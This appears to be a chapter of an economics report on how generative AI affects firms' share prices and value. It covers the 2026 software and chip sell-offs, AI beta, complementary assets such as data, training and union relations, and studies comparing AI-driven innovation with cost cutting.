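Model builders had more mixed results. Use of closed models from the four leading American laboratories grew almost fortyfold on OpenRouter over the same 18 months, but their share of all use fell from 64% to 23%. Whether this helped or hurt the laboratories' shareholders depends on prices and costs, which token counts don't measure.

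### The fall in software and service shares in early 2026

At the start of 2026, investors worried that AI would deliver too little. Bloomberg Law's *AI ‘Fatigue’ Leaves Investors Focused on S&P’s Other 493 Stocks* (2026) described money moving out of the largest technology companies in early January, after three years in which bets on AI had helped the market gain 78%. Within a month, some investors worried instead that AI would deliver too much.

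Early in February Anthropic released AI tools for legal, financial, sales and marketing work. From February 3 to 5 the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, fell 2.5%. Barnes and Raghavan (2026), in *The US market's take on AI disruption*, find that the 15 worst performers among the index's 43 sectors included software and many service sectors whose staff work mainly with information, such as finance, real estate, media and medical services. In a finer industry breakdown, broadcasters, media agencies, publishers and video game makers were among the worst performers.

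Barnes and Raghavan, of the index provider FTSE Russell, read this as investors starting to separate the firms that will disrupt others from those that will be disrupted. They call the evidence preliminary, partly because many companies reported earnings that week. The market also recovered most of its loss the next day, though that is only weak evidence that the sectors that had fallen furthest recovered too.

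Software shares did not recover for long. By late February they were a third below their recent peak, while the S&P 500 was almost where it had ended 2025, according to figures from *The Economist* in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. E&M Plus, an Italian management journal, reports that shares of firms that make software for services fell more than 20% within a few days. One influence was an essay by Citrini Research, presented as a scenario and not a forecast, that imagined AI destroying the business of many established companies.

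IBM's shares fell 13% on February 23, probably because Anthropic had been promoting its tools as a way to modernise code written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that many banks and insurers still use in their central systems. IBM earns money from these old systems and from helping clients replace them.

In a small study, *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) used this episode to compare firms that service old computer systems with firms that use them. The sample was 31 listed firms: eight vendors of these services (such as IBM, Accenture and Cognizant), sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that probably depend on old systems, and seven large software and cloud firms as a comparison group. Gong expected AI that could rewrite old code to take revenue from the vendors and lower the financial firms' future costs.

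The table gives average abnormal returns in per cent from the trading day before each date to the day after it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Vendors (8 firms) | Financial users (16 firms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | Anthropic announcement about service delivery | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| February 24 | Investors' reaction to the COBOL news | −6.4 | −2.6 |
| March 5 | Anthropic report on AI and jobs | 0.0 | −3.1 |

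In February the vendors lost most, as Gong predicted. The users lost too, although cheaper modernisation should have helped them. Investors may have thought that the users' competitors would gain as much, or that reorganising old systems would be costly. Gong suggests that a worry similar to the second grew in March, when attention turned from what the tools could do to how firms would have to adjust.

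The choice of benchmark leaves room for other explanations. Gong measured every abnormal return against the seven software and cloud firms, including Salesforce, Adobe, ServiceNow and Intuit, so the figures compare the vendors and banks with companies whose shares were under pressure from fears about AI. If software shares bounced after a bad week, a bank whose price hadn't moved could appear to have lost value. A new war in the Middle East had also begun by March 5 and could have affected bank and software shares differently.

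The February result also depends heavily on one day, February 23, when almost all of the vendors' loss occurred. From February 24 to 25 their average abnormal return was only −0.9%, and the financial firms' was slightly positive. If IBM's abnormal return was close to its 13% fall, IBM accounts for about 1.6 points of the vendors' 6.4-point average loss, and the other seven still lost more than 5% on average. Because the eight firms received the same news at the same time, they provide less evidence than eight independent observations would. Gong calls the study exploratory.

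It nevertheless tests exposure scores directly. Gong counted terms such as "mainframe", "COBOL" and "core banking" in each firm's regulatory filings, giving the most specific terms the most weight. A firm that sells mainframe services and a bank that runs on mainframes can both score high. In a regression across the 31 firms, the score did not significantly predict the February returns. Being a vendor was associated with a return 2.6 points lower, a borderline significant result. The test is weak with so few firms, but it suggests that how a company makes its money is a better guide than how often it mentions a technology.

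Investors' mood also changed outside software. According to FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk*, the research firm Prometeia found that investors had been pricing in productivity gains across the economy but had become cautious, especially about services. Academic economists were less sure the sell-off was justified. The Kent Clark Center, which polls them, asked finance experts whether an AI productivity boom in services over five years would substantially lower the valuations of firms with many white-collar workers. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. Anil Kashyap, one of the respondents, thought the Citrini scenario assumed large organisations could change much faster than they really do.

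### AppLovin, Moderna and the software puzzle

AI beta can be negative, but the firms at the two ends of the ranking suggest that its sign doesn't reliably show whether AI helps or threatens a firm. AppLovin, at the top, makes advertising software, not chips or general-purpose AI models, and software is the sector that investors sold in February. Moderna, at the bottom, has no products that a chatbot can replace.

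AI could explain both rankings. For AppLovin, for example, AI makes apps easier to write, and more apps mean more advertising. But the ranking may instead reflect other characteristics of the firms and their shares. Borri and colleagues found that firms with high AI betas tend to be profitable and to have risen in price over the previous year, while firms with volatile shares and heavy research spending tend to have low AI betas. AppLovin is profitable and its shares soared in 2024, while Moderna spends heavily on research and has a volatile share price. Health companies also have the most negative average AI beta of any industry, which makes a special effect of AI on Moderna less likely.

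Technology firms are no easier to sort. Borri and colleagues say that the sector's near-zero average combines strongly positive betas at semiconductor and AI-infrastructure firms with negative ones elsewhere in technology. Western Digital, which makes data storage, and Lumentum, which makes optical components, fit that description, but the chipmakers AMD and ON Semiconductor have negative betas.

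Subscription software is the hardest case. Borri and colleagues estimated the AI beta of a portfolio of about 142 such companies. Over the whole sample, a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use was associated with a return only 0.18 points higher that week, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the last quarter of the data, which overlaps the sell-off, the figure was 0.96 points. Judged by AI beta, software firms looked like clear beneficiaries of AI while investors were selling their shares for fear that AI would hurt them.

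Software shares can fall overall and still have a positive AI beta, because the regression compares weeks with one another. If they fell by 2% in an average week but by only 1% in weeks when AI use grew unusually fast, their AI beta would be positive, and the regression's intercept would capture the steady decline. News of a new tool may also arrive well before people's use of it shows up in the token counts. The estimate for the last quarter uses only about 13 weekly observations, so its t-statistic of 3.1 is less reassuring than it would be in a longer sample. A firm's AI beta therefore can't show whether investors think AI will destroy its business.

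### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI-linked shares fell again in the autumn, and chip makers fell further than technology shares in general. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, 2026). The PHLX semiconductor index, which lost 9.1% in the DeepSeek episode, lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, 2026). After another fall on December 4, the Nasdaq was slightly below its November 5 level.

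Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about AI financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. These are mainly threats to suppliers. In January 2025 investors feared that AI developers would need fewer chips, and in autumn 2026 they doubted that buyers could keep paying for so many.

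Chip shares usually move more than the Nasdaq, so their larger loss partly reflects the general fall. If they normally move one and a half times as much, a 12% fall in the Nasdaq would account for about 18 points of their 25% loss. The remaining seven points are a rough estimate of the loss specific to chip makers.

Comparing chip makers' shares with software shares would be more informative. If investors had come to expect less from AI, the software shares they sold in February should have held up better than chip makers' shares, because weaker AI would compete less with software firms. If both groups fell equally after adjusting for their usual swings, a general retreat from technology shares would be the better explanation.

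### How long an exposure ranking lasts

Taboga's data include returns for eight companies for both Chinese releases. The rank correlation between their returns in the two episodes is 0.29, which could easily arise by chance with so few firms. Meta had the second-best return in January 2025 and the second-worst in July 2026. Gong's two groups changed places in less than two weeks, although the benchmark may partly explain the change.

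Investors can also come to see high exposure as a threat rather than a benefit, even if the ranking of firms stays the same. IBM and Intuit score high on workforce exposure, and high-scoring firms outperformed others in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Programmers are still among the most exposed workers, so software companies would probably rank high today. Yet in early 2026 investors sold shares in such companies because of what AI could do. Tracking the original long-short portfolio, with its 2022 rankings, through February 2026 would show whether the reversal holds for exposed firms generally or only for software and IT services.

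AI beta can even change sign depending on the type of use. Energy companies' shares tend to rise by 0.51 points for each standard deviation of weekly growth in short prompts, and to fall by 0.46 points for each standard deviation of growth in long prompts. Because Borri and colleagues' betas also change from week to week, a list of winners made in one quarter may be out of date in the next.

A firm's position in the value chain usually changes more slowly than its score. Nvidia was a supplier in all of these episodes, and investors could have worked out beforehand that doubts about spending on chips would hurt it more than the release of a rival model at the usual price. But they would still have had to guess which kind of news was coming. New firms also keep going public. Zhipu and MiniMax, the largest losers in July 2026, were not yet listed when DeepSeek released R1, so no ranking of listed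 firms from that time could have included them.

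## The complementary assets that turn AI into value

Two insurers with the same position in the AI value chain, the same mix of staff and the same chatbot can earn very different profits. Economists usually look for the explanation in complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides AI to profit from it, such as well-kept data, skilled staff, software and reorganised work.

### Why the tool alone gives no lasting edge

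The underlying argument comes from a 1986 paper by the economist David Teece about why inventors often earn less from an invention than their imitators do. One of his examples was the CT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the early 1970s. EMI left the business within about a decade, while General Electric, which already sold and serviced X-ray machines in hospitals, prospered.

Teece starts from two premises. An invention rarely earns money on its own, because somebody has to make it, sell it and service it. Rivals can also often copy it, and their competition lowers the price until the invention earns no more than an ordinary investment. But the assets needed to make, sell and service the invention may be much harder to copy. Anyone can hire a delivery company at the market price, whereas a network of engineers who know the hospitals they serve takes years to build. If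 the invention is worth little without such a network, and few firms have one, those firms keep the profit that others lose to competition.

A firm has trouble keeping the gains from generative AI because its rivals can take out the same subscription. Suppose several firms sell the same service for 100, which just covers their costs, including a normal return. A chatbot cuts each firm's cost by 10. If competition is strong, the price falls to 90 and customers get the whole saving. Now suppose one of the firms has ten years of well-organised customer records, which let the chatbot save it 25 instead of 10. Its cost falls to 75, the price stays at 90 because the other firms can't go lower, and it earns an extra 15 on each sale.

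The firm keeps the 15 only while the records stay scarce. If a rival builds similar ones, the price falls to 75. If a data company sells them, it can charge the firm up to 15. If the advantage comes from the skills of a few employees instead, they can ask for the 15 in pay. A better chatbot that doesn't need the records would also remove the advantage, so progress in AI can destroy a complement's value as well as raise it.

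The argument also depends on competition. A firm with few rivals can keep the original saving of 10 without any special data. Eisfeldt and colleagues think this is common. They cite research finding that competition in American product markets is low and has declined, and that many employers have some power to hold down wages. A complement therefore matters most in industries where customers can easily switch to a rival.

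Managers seem to underestimate how many of their competitors invest in AI. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues report in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* that about 80% of surveyed firms underestimated the share of comparable competitors investing in AI. The average guess was about 18 percentage points too low. In a randomised trial within the survey, firms that learned what competitors had invested raised their own planned AI investment rates by nearly 2 points, though some of that spending may only help them keep up.

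### The productivity J-curve

Firms spend money on complementary assets before earning anything from them, and accountants record much of that spending as a running cost, not as investment. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) explain how this distorts measured productivity. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to train staff, redesign processes and teach its customers new habits. During this period, it seems to produce less with the same staff. Later it seems to produce more without additional inputs, because the asset that yields the extra output isn't on its books. The error in measured productivity therefore dips and then rises over time, in the shape of a J.

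A hypothetical firm has 100 staff, yearly sales of 100, wages of 80 and other costs of 10. It pays out its yearly profit of 10, and investors require a return of 10%, so it is worth 100. Its recorded assets are also 100. For two years it moves 10 of its staff from serving customers to organising data and redesigning work around AI, and sales fall to 90. From the third year those staff are back at their old jobs, and sales are 104.

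| Period | Sales per worker | Profit | Market value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 1.00 | 10 | 100 |
| Day of the announcement | – | – | 116 |
| Year 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 127 |
| Year 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 140 |
| Year 3 and later | 1.04 | 14 | 140 |

Productivity doesn't really fall in the first two years, because the 10 staff are building a useful asset that isn't counted as output. From the third year, the accounts show 4% more output from the same inputs. That overstates the improvement, because the firm is now also using the asset, which cost it about 21 including interest. A normal 10% return on that is 2.1 a year, so only 1.9 of the extra 4 is a true gain in efficiency.

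The market value, by contrast, rises by 16 on the day of the announcement if investors understand the project and believe in it, even though two years of falling sales and no profit will follow. It then grows by 10% a year until the higher profit arrives. The theory therefore predicts a high valuation alongside poor current productivity for a firm that is investing well, but until year 3 the same pattern could also mean that investors are mistaken.

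The gain of 16 depends on the asset being scarce, in Teece's sense. If every rival can build the same asset at the same cost, competition will push the extra profit down to 2.1 a year, and the firm will be worth 100 on the day of the announcement. It still goes through the dip and the recovery, but its shareholders earn only a normal return. Rivals may not be able to catch up quickly, though. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that the faster a firm builds capital, the more output it loses for each unit it adds, so a rival that tried to do two years' work in one would lose more output to build the same capital.

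They write the error in productivity growth as

measured growth − true growth = s(K) × g(K) − s(I) × g(I)

where K is the stock of hidden capital, I is yearly spending on it, g is the growth rate of each, and s is its weight relative to output. Early on, spending grows faster than the stock and measured growth is too low. Later the stock grows faster and measured growth is too high. Once both grow at the same pace, the error disappears, even if the hidden spending is large. Research and development is an example. Investors valued each dollar of it at two to three dollars, but firms have invested in it steadily for decades, so correcting for the hidden capital barely changed measured productivity.

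Software was different because spending on it kept accelerating. In the 2021 published version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden capital linked to computers and software would raise measured American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. They found that AI's effect was still small but growing.

To estimate the hidden capital, they compared companies' market values with their recorded assets, assuming that investors price firms correctly. In the example, the firm is worth 40 more than its recorded assets. About 21 of that is what the hidden asset cost, and the other 19 is profit from having something rivals lack. Their model assumes competitive firms, which earn no such profit, so it would count the 19 as hidden capital or as the cost of building it. The method would also count investors' overoptimism as hidden capital, so it is risky to apply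 to AI companies' share prices at the height of a boom.

#### The dip in real firms

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau data on American factories for 2017 and 2021. Factories that began using AI in production lost productivity at first, but early adopters later grew faster on average. The later gain applies to factories that got through the early losses, so it overstates what an average factory could expect when it started using AI.

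At least some of the losses were also real, not just an effect of accounting. Half-finished goods piled up, and the factories bought robots and shed workers. In the Census Bureau's version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran and her co-authors call the evidence causal and also report lower short-run profitability. The firm's 10 staff in the worked example were building something valuable throughout, but a factory with a clogged production line loses output that correcting the accounts can't recover.

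Profits at large companies follow a similar pattern. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares firms at different stages of adoption between 2016 and 2025. Early-stage adopters were 1% to 3% less profitable than non-adopters, while firms that had embedded AI deeply were around 6% more profitable. Revenue per employee showed no significant link with adoption. The profit pattern only suggests a J-curve, because the early and deep adopters are mostly different companies. The technology sector accounted for two-thirds of deep adoption in 2025, and its firms may have been more profitable all along. Adoption was also not significantly correlated with capital spending, since firms mostly buy AI as a service. That fits the idea that much of the cost never appears as investment.

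### Data

Firms choose how much to spend on data, software and training, and well-run firms probably spend more on all three. To show that a complement causes a gain, researchers therefore need firms that have more of it for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

Eisfeldt and colleagues used two measures to test the role of data. For one, they gave a language model the business description from each firm's annual report and asked how much evidence it contained of data valuable for generative AI. The model looked for mentions of six topics, such as data collection, infrastructure and privacy rules, and scored each firm from 0 (none) to 3 (high). The median firm scored 1.

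The other measure, which follows work by Abis and Veldkamp, estimates the share of a firm's staff who manage data. A job advertisement counted as data management if it named at least three skills from a list. Eisfeldt and colleagues calculated the share of such advertisements in each occupation and averaged these shares over each firm's staff. The result was 0.9% at the median firm and 2.3% at the top tenth. The measure relies on the assumption that a firm with many data managers has valuable data, so a firm that pays someone else to look after its data would score too low.

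They then asked whether workforce exposure raised share prices more at data-rich firms in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. With the annual-report score, written as d, the estimated effect of exposure on a firm's abnormal return is

−0.035 + 0.216 × d

The table converts this into percentage points for a firm whose exposure is one standard deviation higher.

| Evidence of useful data | Effect on abnormal return |
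|---|---|
| None (0) | −0.3 |
| Little (1) | 1.4 |
| Moderate (2) | 3.1 |
| High (3) | 4.8 |

Exposure added no value at firms without useful data. The staff-based measure gives a similar result: the effect is about 0.2 points at the median firm and 1.5 points at the 90th-percentile firm.

The same regression implies that data was of little use to firms with few exposed tasks. Each extra point on the data score was associated with returns about 1.2 points lower at a firm with 28% exposure and 2.2 points higher at a firm with 44%. The association turns positive at about 34% exposure, slightly below the average firm's. The negative association at low exposure is less certain than the positive one at high exposure, because the estimate behind it is significant only at the 10% level.

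Eisfeldt and colleagues argue that data is usually specific to the firm that collected it, so new entrants will find it harder to compete the gains away. If so, data is a scarce complement of the kind Teece described. Their test covers only two weeks of share prices, so it can't show whether data protects firms from competition. It also doesn't show that data caused the share-price gain. The t-statistics are only just above 2, and the regressions compare firms within industries without controlling for size or AI products. Companies with plenty of data often sell AI, and investors were buying AI sellers during those two weeks.

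### Earlier software knowledge

A firm that has written software for years should find it easier to develop its own AI. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this for companies outside the software industry in *The Value of AI Innovations in Non-IT Firms*, using American patents from 2001 to 2023. A firm with a 10% larger stock of software patents was 0.9% more likely to start patenting AI, compared with 0.4% for a firm with a 10% larger stock of non-AI patents.

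Earlier research gave reason to doubt that the second figure would be positive. Chen and colleagues cite work by Christensen and by Henderson and Clark on established firms that missed new technologies because their existing products gave them little reason to change or because they had organised their research around the old design. On this evidence, older knowledge helped, and knowledge of software helped more.

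The effect seems modest, however. If the 0.9% is a proportional change, a firm with a 2% chance of starting to patent would move to about 2.02%. The result also doesn't show which firms profit, only which start to patent. A firm with able engineers and patient management would probably have more patents of both kinds.

Chen and colleagues come closer to a causal result by studying an event that these firms didn't control. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition program from university researchers, beat its rivals by a wide margin and started the boom in deep learning. The estimated value of AI patents then rose by 32% at firms whose work offered the most scope for AI, so the breakthrough seems to have made these firms' own inventions more valuable. The comparison identifies the effect of the breakthrough but doesn't show that firms with more software knowledge gained more from it.

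### Readiness

Firms may need several complements at once and a plan for using them. Yin, Dewan and Ren (2025), in *Exposure, Readiness, and Firm Valuation of Generative AI*, call this combination of AI strategy and investment "readiness". They split exposure into generative AI's effects on a firm's products, processes and customers, and all three raised firm value in their event study. They then grouped firms by both exposure and readiness.

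| | High readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|
| High exposure | Significant gain | No significant change |
| Low exposure | Significant loss | Not reported in the abstract |

The loss at firms with low exposure and high readiness is the most informative result. If readiness were just a sign of good management, investors should have rewarded it at every firm. Yin and colleagues interpret the loss as a warning against premature or badly matched AI projects. In the estimates from Eisfeldt and colleagues, investors also seem to have marked down firms with plenty of data but few exposed tasks.

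Neither result shows what would happen if an exposed firm prepared for AI. Managers who expect to gain from AI prepare for it, so readiness may partly reflect what they knew about their own business. Investors may also have rewarded ready firms because those firms had already been talking about AI.

### Software, training and skills

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) measures output, not share prices. The European Investment Bank and the Bank for International Settlements both published the study, which uses a yearly survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States from 2019 to 2024. A firm counts as an adopter if it uses big data analytics or AI in at least part of its business, so much of what the study measures is older than chatbots.

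Adopters' sales per employee were 16% higher than those of other firms of similar size and age in the same country, sector and year. After controls for total assets, profitability, debt and recent investment, the gap was 2.8%. But firms that adopt AI may differ in ways these controls miss, so Aldasoro and colleagues replaced each European firm's own answer about AI use with a prediction based on the five most similar American firms in the same sector and size class. If most of those five used AI, they counted the European firm as an adopter. Predicted adopters had labour productivity about 4% higher and no fewer employees. When productivity was measured by value added instead of sales, the gain was 3.4%.

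The true effect of AI may be smaller than the 4% that Aldasoro and colleagues call causal. Their prediction of adoption removes influences that affect only European adopters. However, they judged similarity by investment per employee, recent innovation, whether the firm had issued bonds or shares, and whether it used a formal system to monitor performance. Within a sector and size class, a firm is therefore predicted to adopt AI mainly because it invests, innovates or monitors itself more than other firms do. Those habits could raise productivity without AI, and the regression doesn't control for innovation or monitoring.

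They then tested whether the gain from AI was larger at firms that also spent more on other things. For each item, the table shows how much the estimated gain changes when a firm spends an extra 1% of its total assets on that item in the same year.

| Spending | Change in the gain from AI, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Training | +5.9 |
| Software, data and IT networks | +2.4 |
| Business processes and organisation | +1.2 (not significant) |
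| Land and buildings | +0.7 |
| Machinery and equipment | 0.0 (not significant) |
| Research and development | −0.5 (not significant) |

For a firm with €20 million of assets, 1% is €200,000, which would be a large training budget for many firms. The estimates for training and software are imprecise, and the gap between them could be due to chance. With no spending on training, the estimated gain from AI was 3.5% and not statistically significant.

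These interactions show only that the complements accompany larger gains. Aldasoro and colleagues used adoption among American firms to predict AI adoption, but they used firms' own reported spending on training and software, and a business that is already doing well can afford more of both. The weak result for reorganisation doesn't contradict the J-curve, because reorganising lowers output at first and the survey measures spending and productivity at about the same time.

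The best causal evidence on skills concerns individuals. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in education on how well people work with AI, which the paper calls AI interaction competence. Training and a structured approach to the task narrowed the differences between users without lowering average performance. If a little training can close the gap, rivals can provide it too, so basic chatbot skill is a complement that every firm needs but none can profit from for long.

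Deeper skills are scarcer, but part of their value goes to the workers who have them. In the European data, firms predicted to adopt AI paid average wages 3.3% higher, with no significant change in employment. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore conclude that workers have so far shared in the gains. The study doesn't directly measure how much of the 4% was left for shareholders after the pay rises.

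#### What firms say holds them back

In the ECB's survey of about 6,000 euro-area firms, non-users and light users of AI most often named a lack of AI skills as a barrier, followed by concerns about data, privacy and ethics, and then incompatibility with existing systems. Ferrando and colleagues found no significant difference in productivity between users and non-users on average. Users were more likely to report higher productivity in information technology and research, where skills and suitable systems are probably already common.

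This agrees with the idea that AI pays only with the right complements, but managers' explanations are weak evidence, because a firm that sees no use for AI may find it easier to say that it lacks skills. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that managers of American factories cited cost and the lack of a suitable use most often as barriers, ahead of expertise. AI use was associated with cloud computing, predictive analytics, larger size and structured management, but older on-site computer systems and earlier productivity didn't predict it.

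Ferrando and colleagues found that intensive AI use is much more common at firms founded around or after the arrival of advanced language models in late 2022 than at older firms. These young firms can design their work around AI from the start and may avoid most of the dip in the J-curve, but they lack the decade of customer records that an established firm may have. Which type of firm has the advantage depends on whether data or reorganised work is the scarcer complement in its industry.

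### Labour unions

Reorganising work requires the staff's cooperation, so a firm's relationship with its employees may also be a complement to AI. In *Labor Unions and AI Investment*, Park, Lee and colleagues compared multi-year changes in AI investment and firm value at listed American companies that became unionised with changes at others. They used data on the firms' staff to measure AI investment. Unionised firms invested more cautiously, especially where employees felt less secure in their jobs and AI was more likely to disrupt operations. But AI investment was associated with a larger increase in firm value at unionised firms, particularly where employees were more involved and more satisfied with their job security.

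Park and colleagues suggest that unions make managers examine AI projects more carefully and carry them out with more regard for workers. If so, a good relationship with staff is an asset that rivals will find hard to copy, because it takes years to build and cannot be bought.

The stronger link with value could also arise just because unionised firms drop their weakest projects. Suppose a firm has five possible AI projects of equal cost, worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to its shareholders. Without a union it carries out all five, for a total of 15 and an average of 3. With a union it carries out only the best two, which raises the average to 4.5 but lowers the total to 9. AI investment would then look more valuable at the unionised firm, although its shareholders had gained less. Workers may also vote for a union after changes at the firm that themselves affect its value. Comparing firms where the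 union narrowly won the vote with firms where it narrowly lost would deal with much of this selection problem. Measuring total firm value, not value per unit of AI investment, would show whether shareholders were better off.

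## Innovation or cost cutting: which uses of AI raise a firm's value

Firms with the data, skills and staff for AI still have to decide what to use it for. They can use it to do work that employees used to do while selling the same products, or to develop products they couldn't offer before. Many projects do some of both. Shareholders care about the difference because the two uses can need very different amounts of capital to produce the same extra profit.

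A hypothetical firm has yearly sales of 100, costs of 90 and assets of 100. It pays out its profit of 10 every year, and investors require a return of 10%, so it is worth 100. If AI cuts its costs by 2%, profit rises to 11.8 and the firm is worth 118. If AI instead helps it launch new products that raise both sales and costs by a fifth, profit rises to 12 and the firm is worth 120. But if the new products need 20 of extra equipment and inventory, shareholders put in 20 to gain 20 and are no better off. They gain only if the new products earn more than 10% on the extra capital, perhaps because rivals can't copy them quickly.

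Tobin's q, market value divided by assets, would be 1.18 after the cost cut and still 1 after the expansion. A study can therefore find that AI makes firms bigger without showing that it makes their shareholders richer.

### Firms that hired AI specialists in the 2010s

Babina and colleagues carried out the main study of AI investment and firm value before ChatGPT. They compared changes between 2010 and 2018 in the share of employees who worked on AI with changes in sales, employment and market value at 1,052 listed American companies outside the technology sector. Comparing changes removes the influence of firm characteristics that stay fixed. They also controlled for each firm's industry and for its size, age, cash and local labour market in 2010.

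The table gives the estimated effect, in per cent, of a one-standard-deviation larger rise in the AI share. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome, 2010–2018 | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 19.5 | 6 to 33 |
| Employees | 18.1 | 1 to 35 |
| Market value | 22.3 | 5 to 39 |
| Operating expenses | 19.1 | 6 to 32 |
| Sales per worker | 1.3 | −3 to 6 |
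| Product patents | 23.9 | 18 to 30 |
| Process patents | 1.4 | −9 to 12 |
| Trademarks | 13.4 | −2 to 29 |

Firms that hired more AI specialists increased their sales roughly 2% a year faster, but their costs and headcount grew about as fast as their sales. Leaving out the largest 1% or 5% of firms changed little, so the growth was not confined to a few famous companies. The quarter of firms that invested most in AI increased their sales by 31% more than the others, and the top tenth by 54% more.

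Market value here includes the firm's debt, and it rose about as much as sales did. That could fit the expansion in the worked example, where shareholders gain nothing. But Babina and colleagues also found higher share returns at firms that invested in AI, which suggests that shareholders did gain. They warn against reading the 2% a year as the return on hiring AI staff, because the firms probably also spent more on everything else that new products require.

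#### Did AI cause the growth?

Fast-growing firms can afford AI specialists, so growth might cause the hiring. Babina and colleagues checked this by tracing sales year by year. Firms that hired more AI staff had not been growing faster beforehand, and their sales pulled ahead only two to three years afterwards. AI hiring from 2010 to 2015 also predicted growth from 2015 to 2020. Controlling for hiring in robotics, other information technology and ordinary data analysis made little difference to the results.

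A new strategy could still have led a firm both to hire AI staff and to expand, so Babina and colleagues looked for differences in AI hiring that firms hadn't planned. Companies tend to recruit from the same few universities for years. Some universities were already strong in AI research before 2010, when few companies outside the technology industry wanted AI. When demand took off around 2012, those universities had the most AI graduates, and firms with old ties to them could hire AI staff more easily.

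To measure these ties, they calculated the share of each firm's scientists and engineers in 2010 who had graduated from an AI-strong university, meaning one in the top 5% by number of AI researchers. They then used only the part of AI hiring that this share predicts. With all their controls, one standard deviation more AI hiring raised sales by 32%, employment by 33% and market value by 36%. The market-value estimate is significant only at the 10% level. All three estimates are larger than the simple ones, but chance could explain the difference.

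The method works only if the old university ties affected growth solely through AI hiring. Firms with more ties to AI-strong universities had not grown faster before 2010, and Babina and colleagues controlled for ties to top-ten universities and to those strong in computer science generally. Location is harder to rule out. When they compared only firms in the same state, the estimated effect on sales fell from 47% to 32%, and the effect on employment from 58% to 33%. Some of the apparent effect of AI was therefore due to the state a firm was in, and cities within a state can differ just as much.

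#### New products, with no visible savings

Babina and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could make a firm grow. It could cut the cost of existing work, or it could cut the cost of developing new products, because a firm that predicts better wastes fewer experiments and learns sooner what its customers want. They tested the second idea with trademarks, which firms register when a product is ready to sell, and with product patents, whose claims mostly cover products rather than methods of production. Both rose with AI hiring, although the trademark result is only borderline significant. A third measure, how much the product descriptions in a firm's annual reports changed from year to year, also rose, but not significantly once they added controls.

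They found no sign of cheaper production. Process patents, sales per worker and a broader measure of productivity did not increase. Their case studies do include cost-saving uses, such as inventory forecasts at the machinery maker Caterpillar and medical billing at the insurer UnitedHealth, but any savings were too small to show up in the averages. AI hiring up to 2014 also had no positive effect on productivity by 2018, so a short delay doesn't explain the result.

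But the test can miss savings that matter to shareholders. The range for sales per worker runs from −3% to +6%, which includes a gain of 2%, and in the worked example a 2% cut in costs was worth 18% of the firm's value. The results show that firms used AI to grow, but they are much weaker evidence that firms didn't also use it to cut costs.

### Firms that installed AI tools

Acharya and colleagues studied a slightly later wave of AI, dating adoption from a firm's first recorded AI product. These products include machine-learning software such as TensorFlow and Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, but not chatbots, because the data end in 2021. The sample covers 2,600 listed American firms that had filed patents. Of these, 518 adopted AI, the earliest in 2016.

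The study used a "stacked" difference-in-differences design, which grouped adopters by the year they adopted and compared each group's changes with those at firms that had never adopted or had not yet done so. A simpler regression would also compare later adopters with earlier ones. If the earlier adopters were still improving, the later ones would wrongly seem to gain little.

| Outcome | Change at adopters relative to other firms |
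|---|---|
| Patents, third year | +19% |
| Citations to those patents, third year | +39% |
| Patents per dollar of research spending, third year | +18% |
| Research spending | +0.6 points, against an average ratio of 4.7% |
| Productivity, average of three years | +8.9% |
| Employees | +2% to 3%, not significant |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Tobin's q, first year | +0.27, against an average of 2.48 |
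| Tobin's q, third year | +0.16 |

Adopters' lead in patents became significant two years after adoption, and they had not been pulling ahead before then. The increase was just as large when patents on AI itself were excluded. As an example of using AI to invent something else, Acharya and colleagues describe Microsoft's search for a better battery material. AI models cut 32.6 million candidates to about 500,000, and physics simulations narrowed those to about 150. Further AI filters and expert judgement left 18 for the laboratory. The process took less than nine months.

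Three years after adopting AI, firms also had about 14% more inventors, although their total headcount had not changed significantly. More of the inventors were filing their first patent, and teams were larger and combined a wider range of skills. Companies with a single line of business gained more than diversified ones on several measures of patent quality. Acharya and colleagues had expected the opposite because diversified firms have more varied data. They suggest that a focused firm's data may be cleaner and more consistent, and that its managers face less internal competition for money and attention.

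The rise in q matters most directly to shareholders. In the first year it was about 11% of the average adopter's q, more than growth alone would produce in the worked example. It also appears in "total q", which counts intangible capital, so unrecorded software and know-how don't fully explain it. But the gain shrank to about 7% by the third year, while the productivity gain lasted. Investors may have expected too much at first, or the firms may have invested enough to bring their assets closer to their market value.

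#### How firm are these results?

The typical adopter had nearly ten times the assets of the typical firm that never adopted, so the two groups' outcomes may have differed for reasons other than adoption. When Acharya and colleagues reweighted the other firms to match adopters on size, cash and q, the estimated increase in patents fell from 19% to 14% and was significant only at the 10% level. The estimated increase in citations fell from 39% to 17%.

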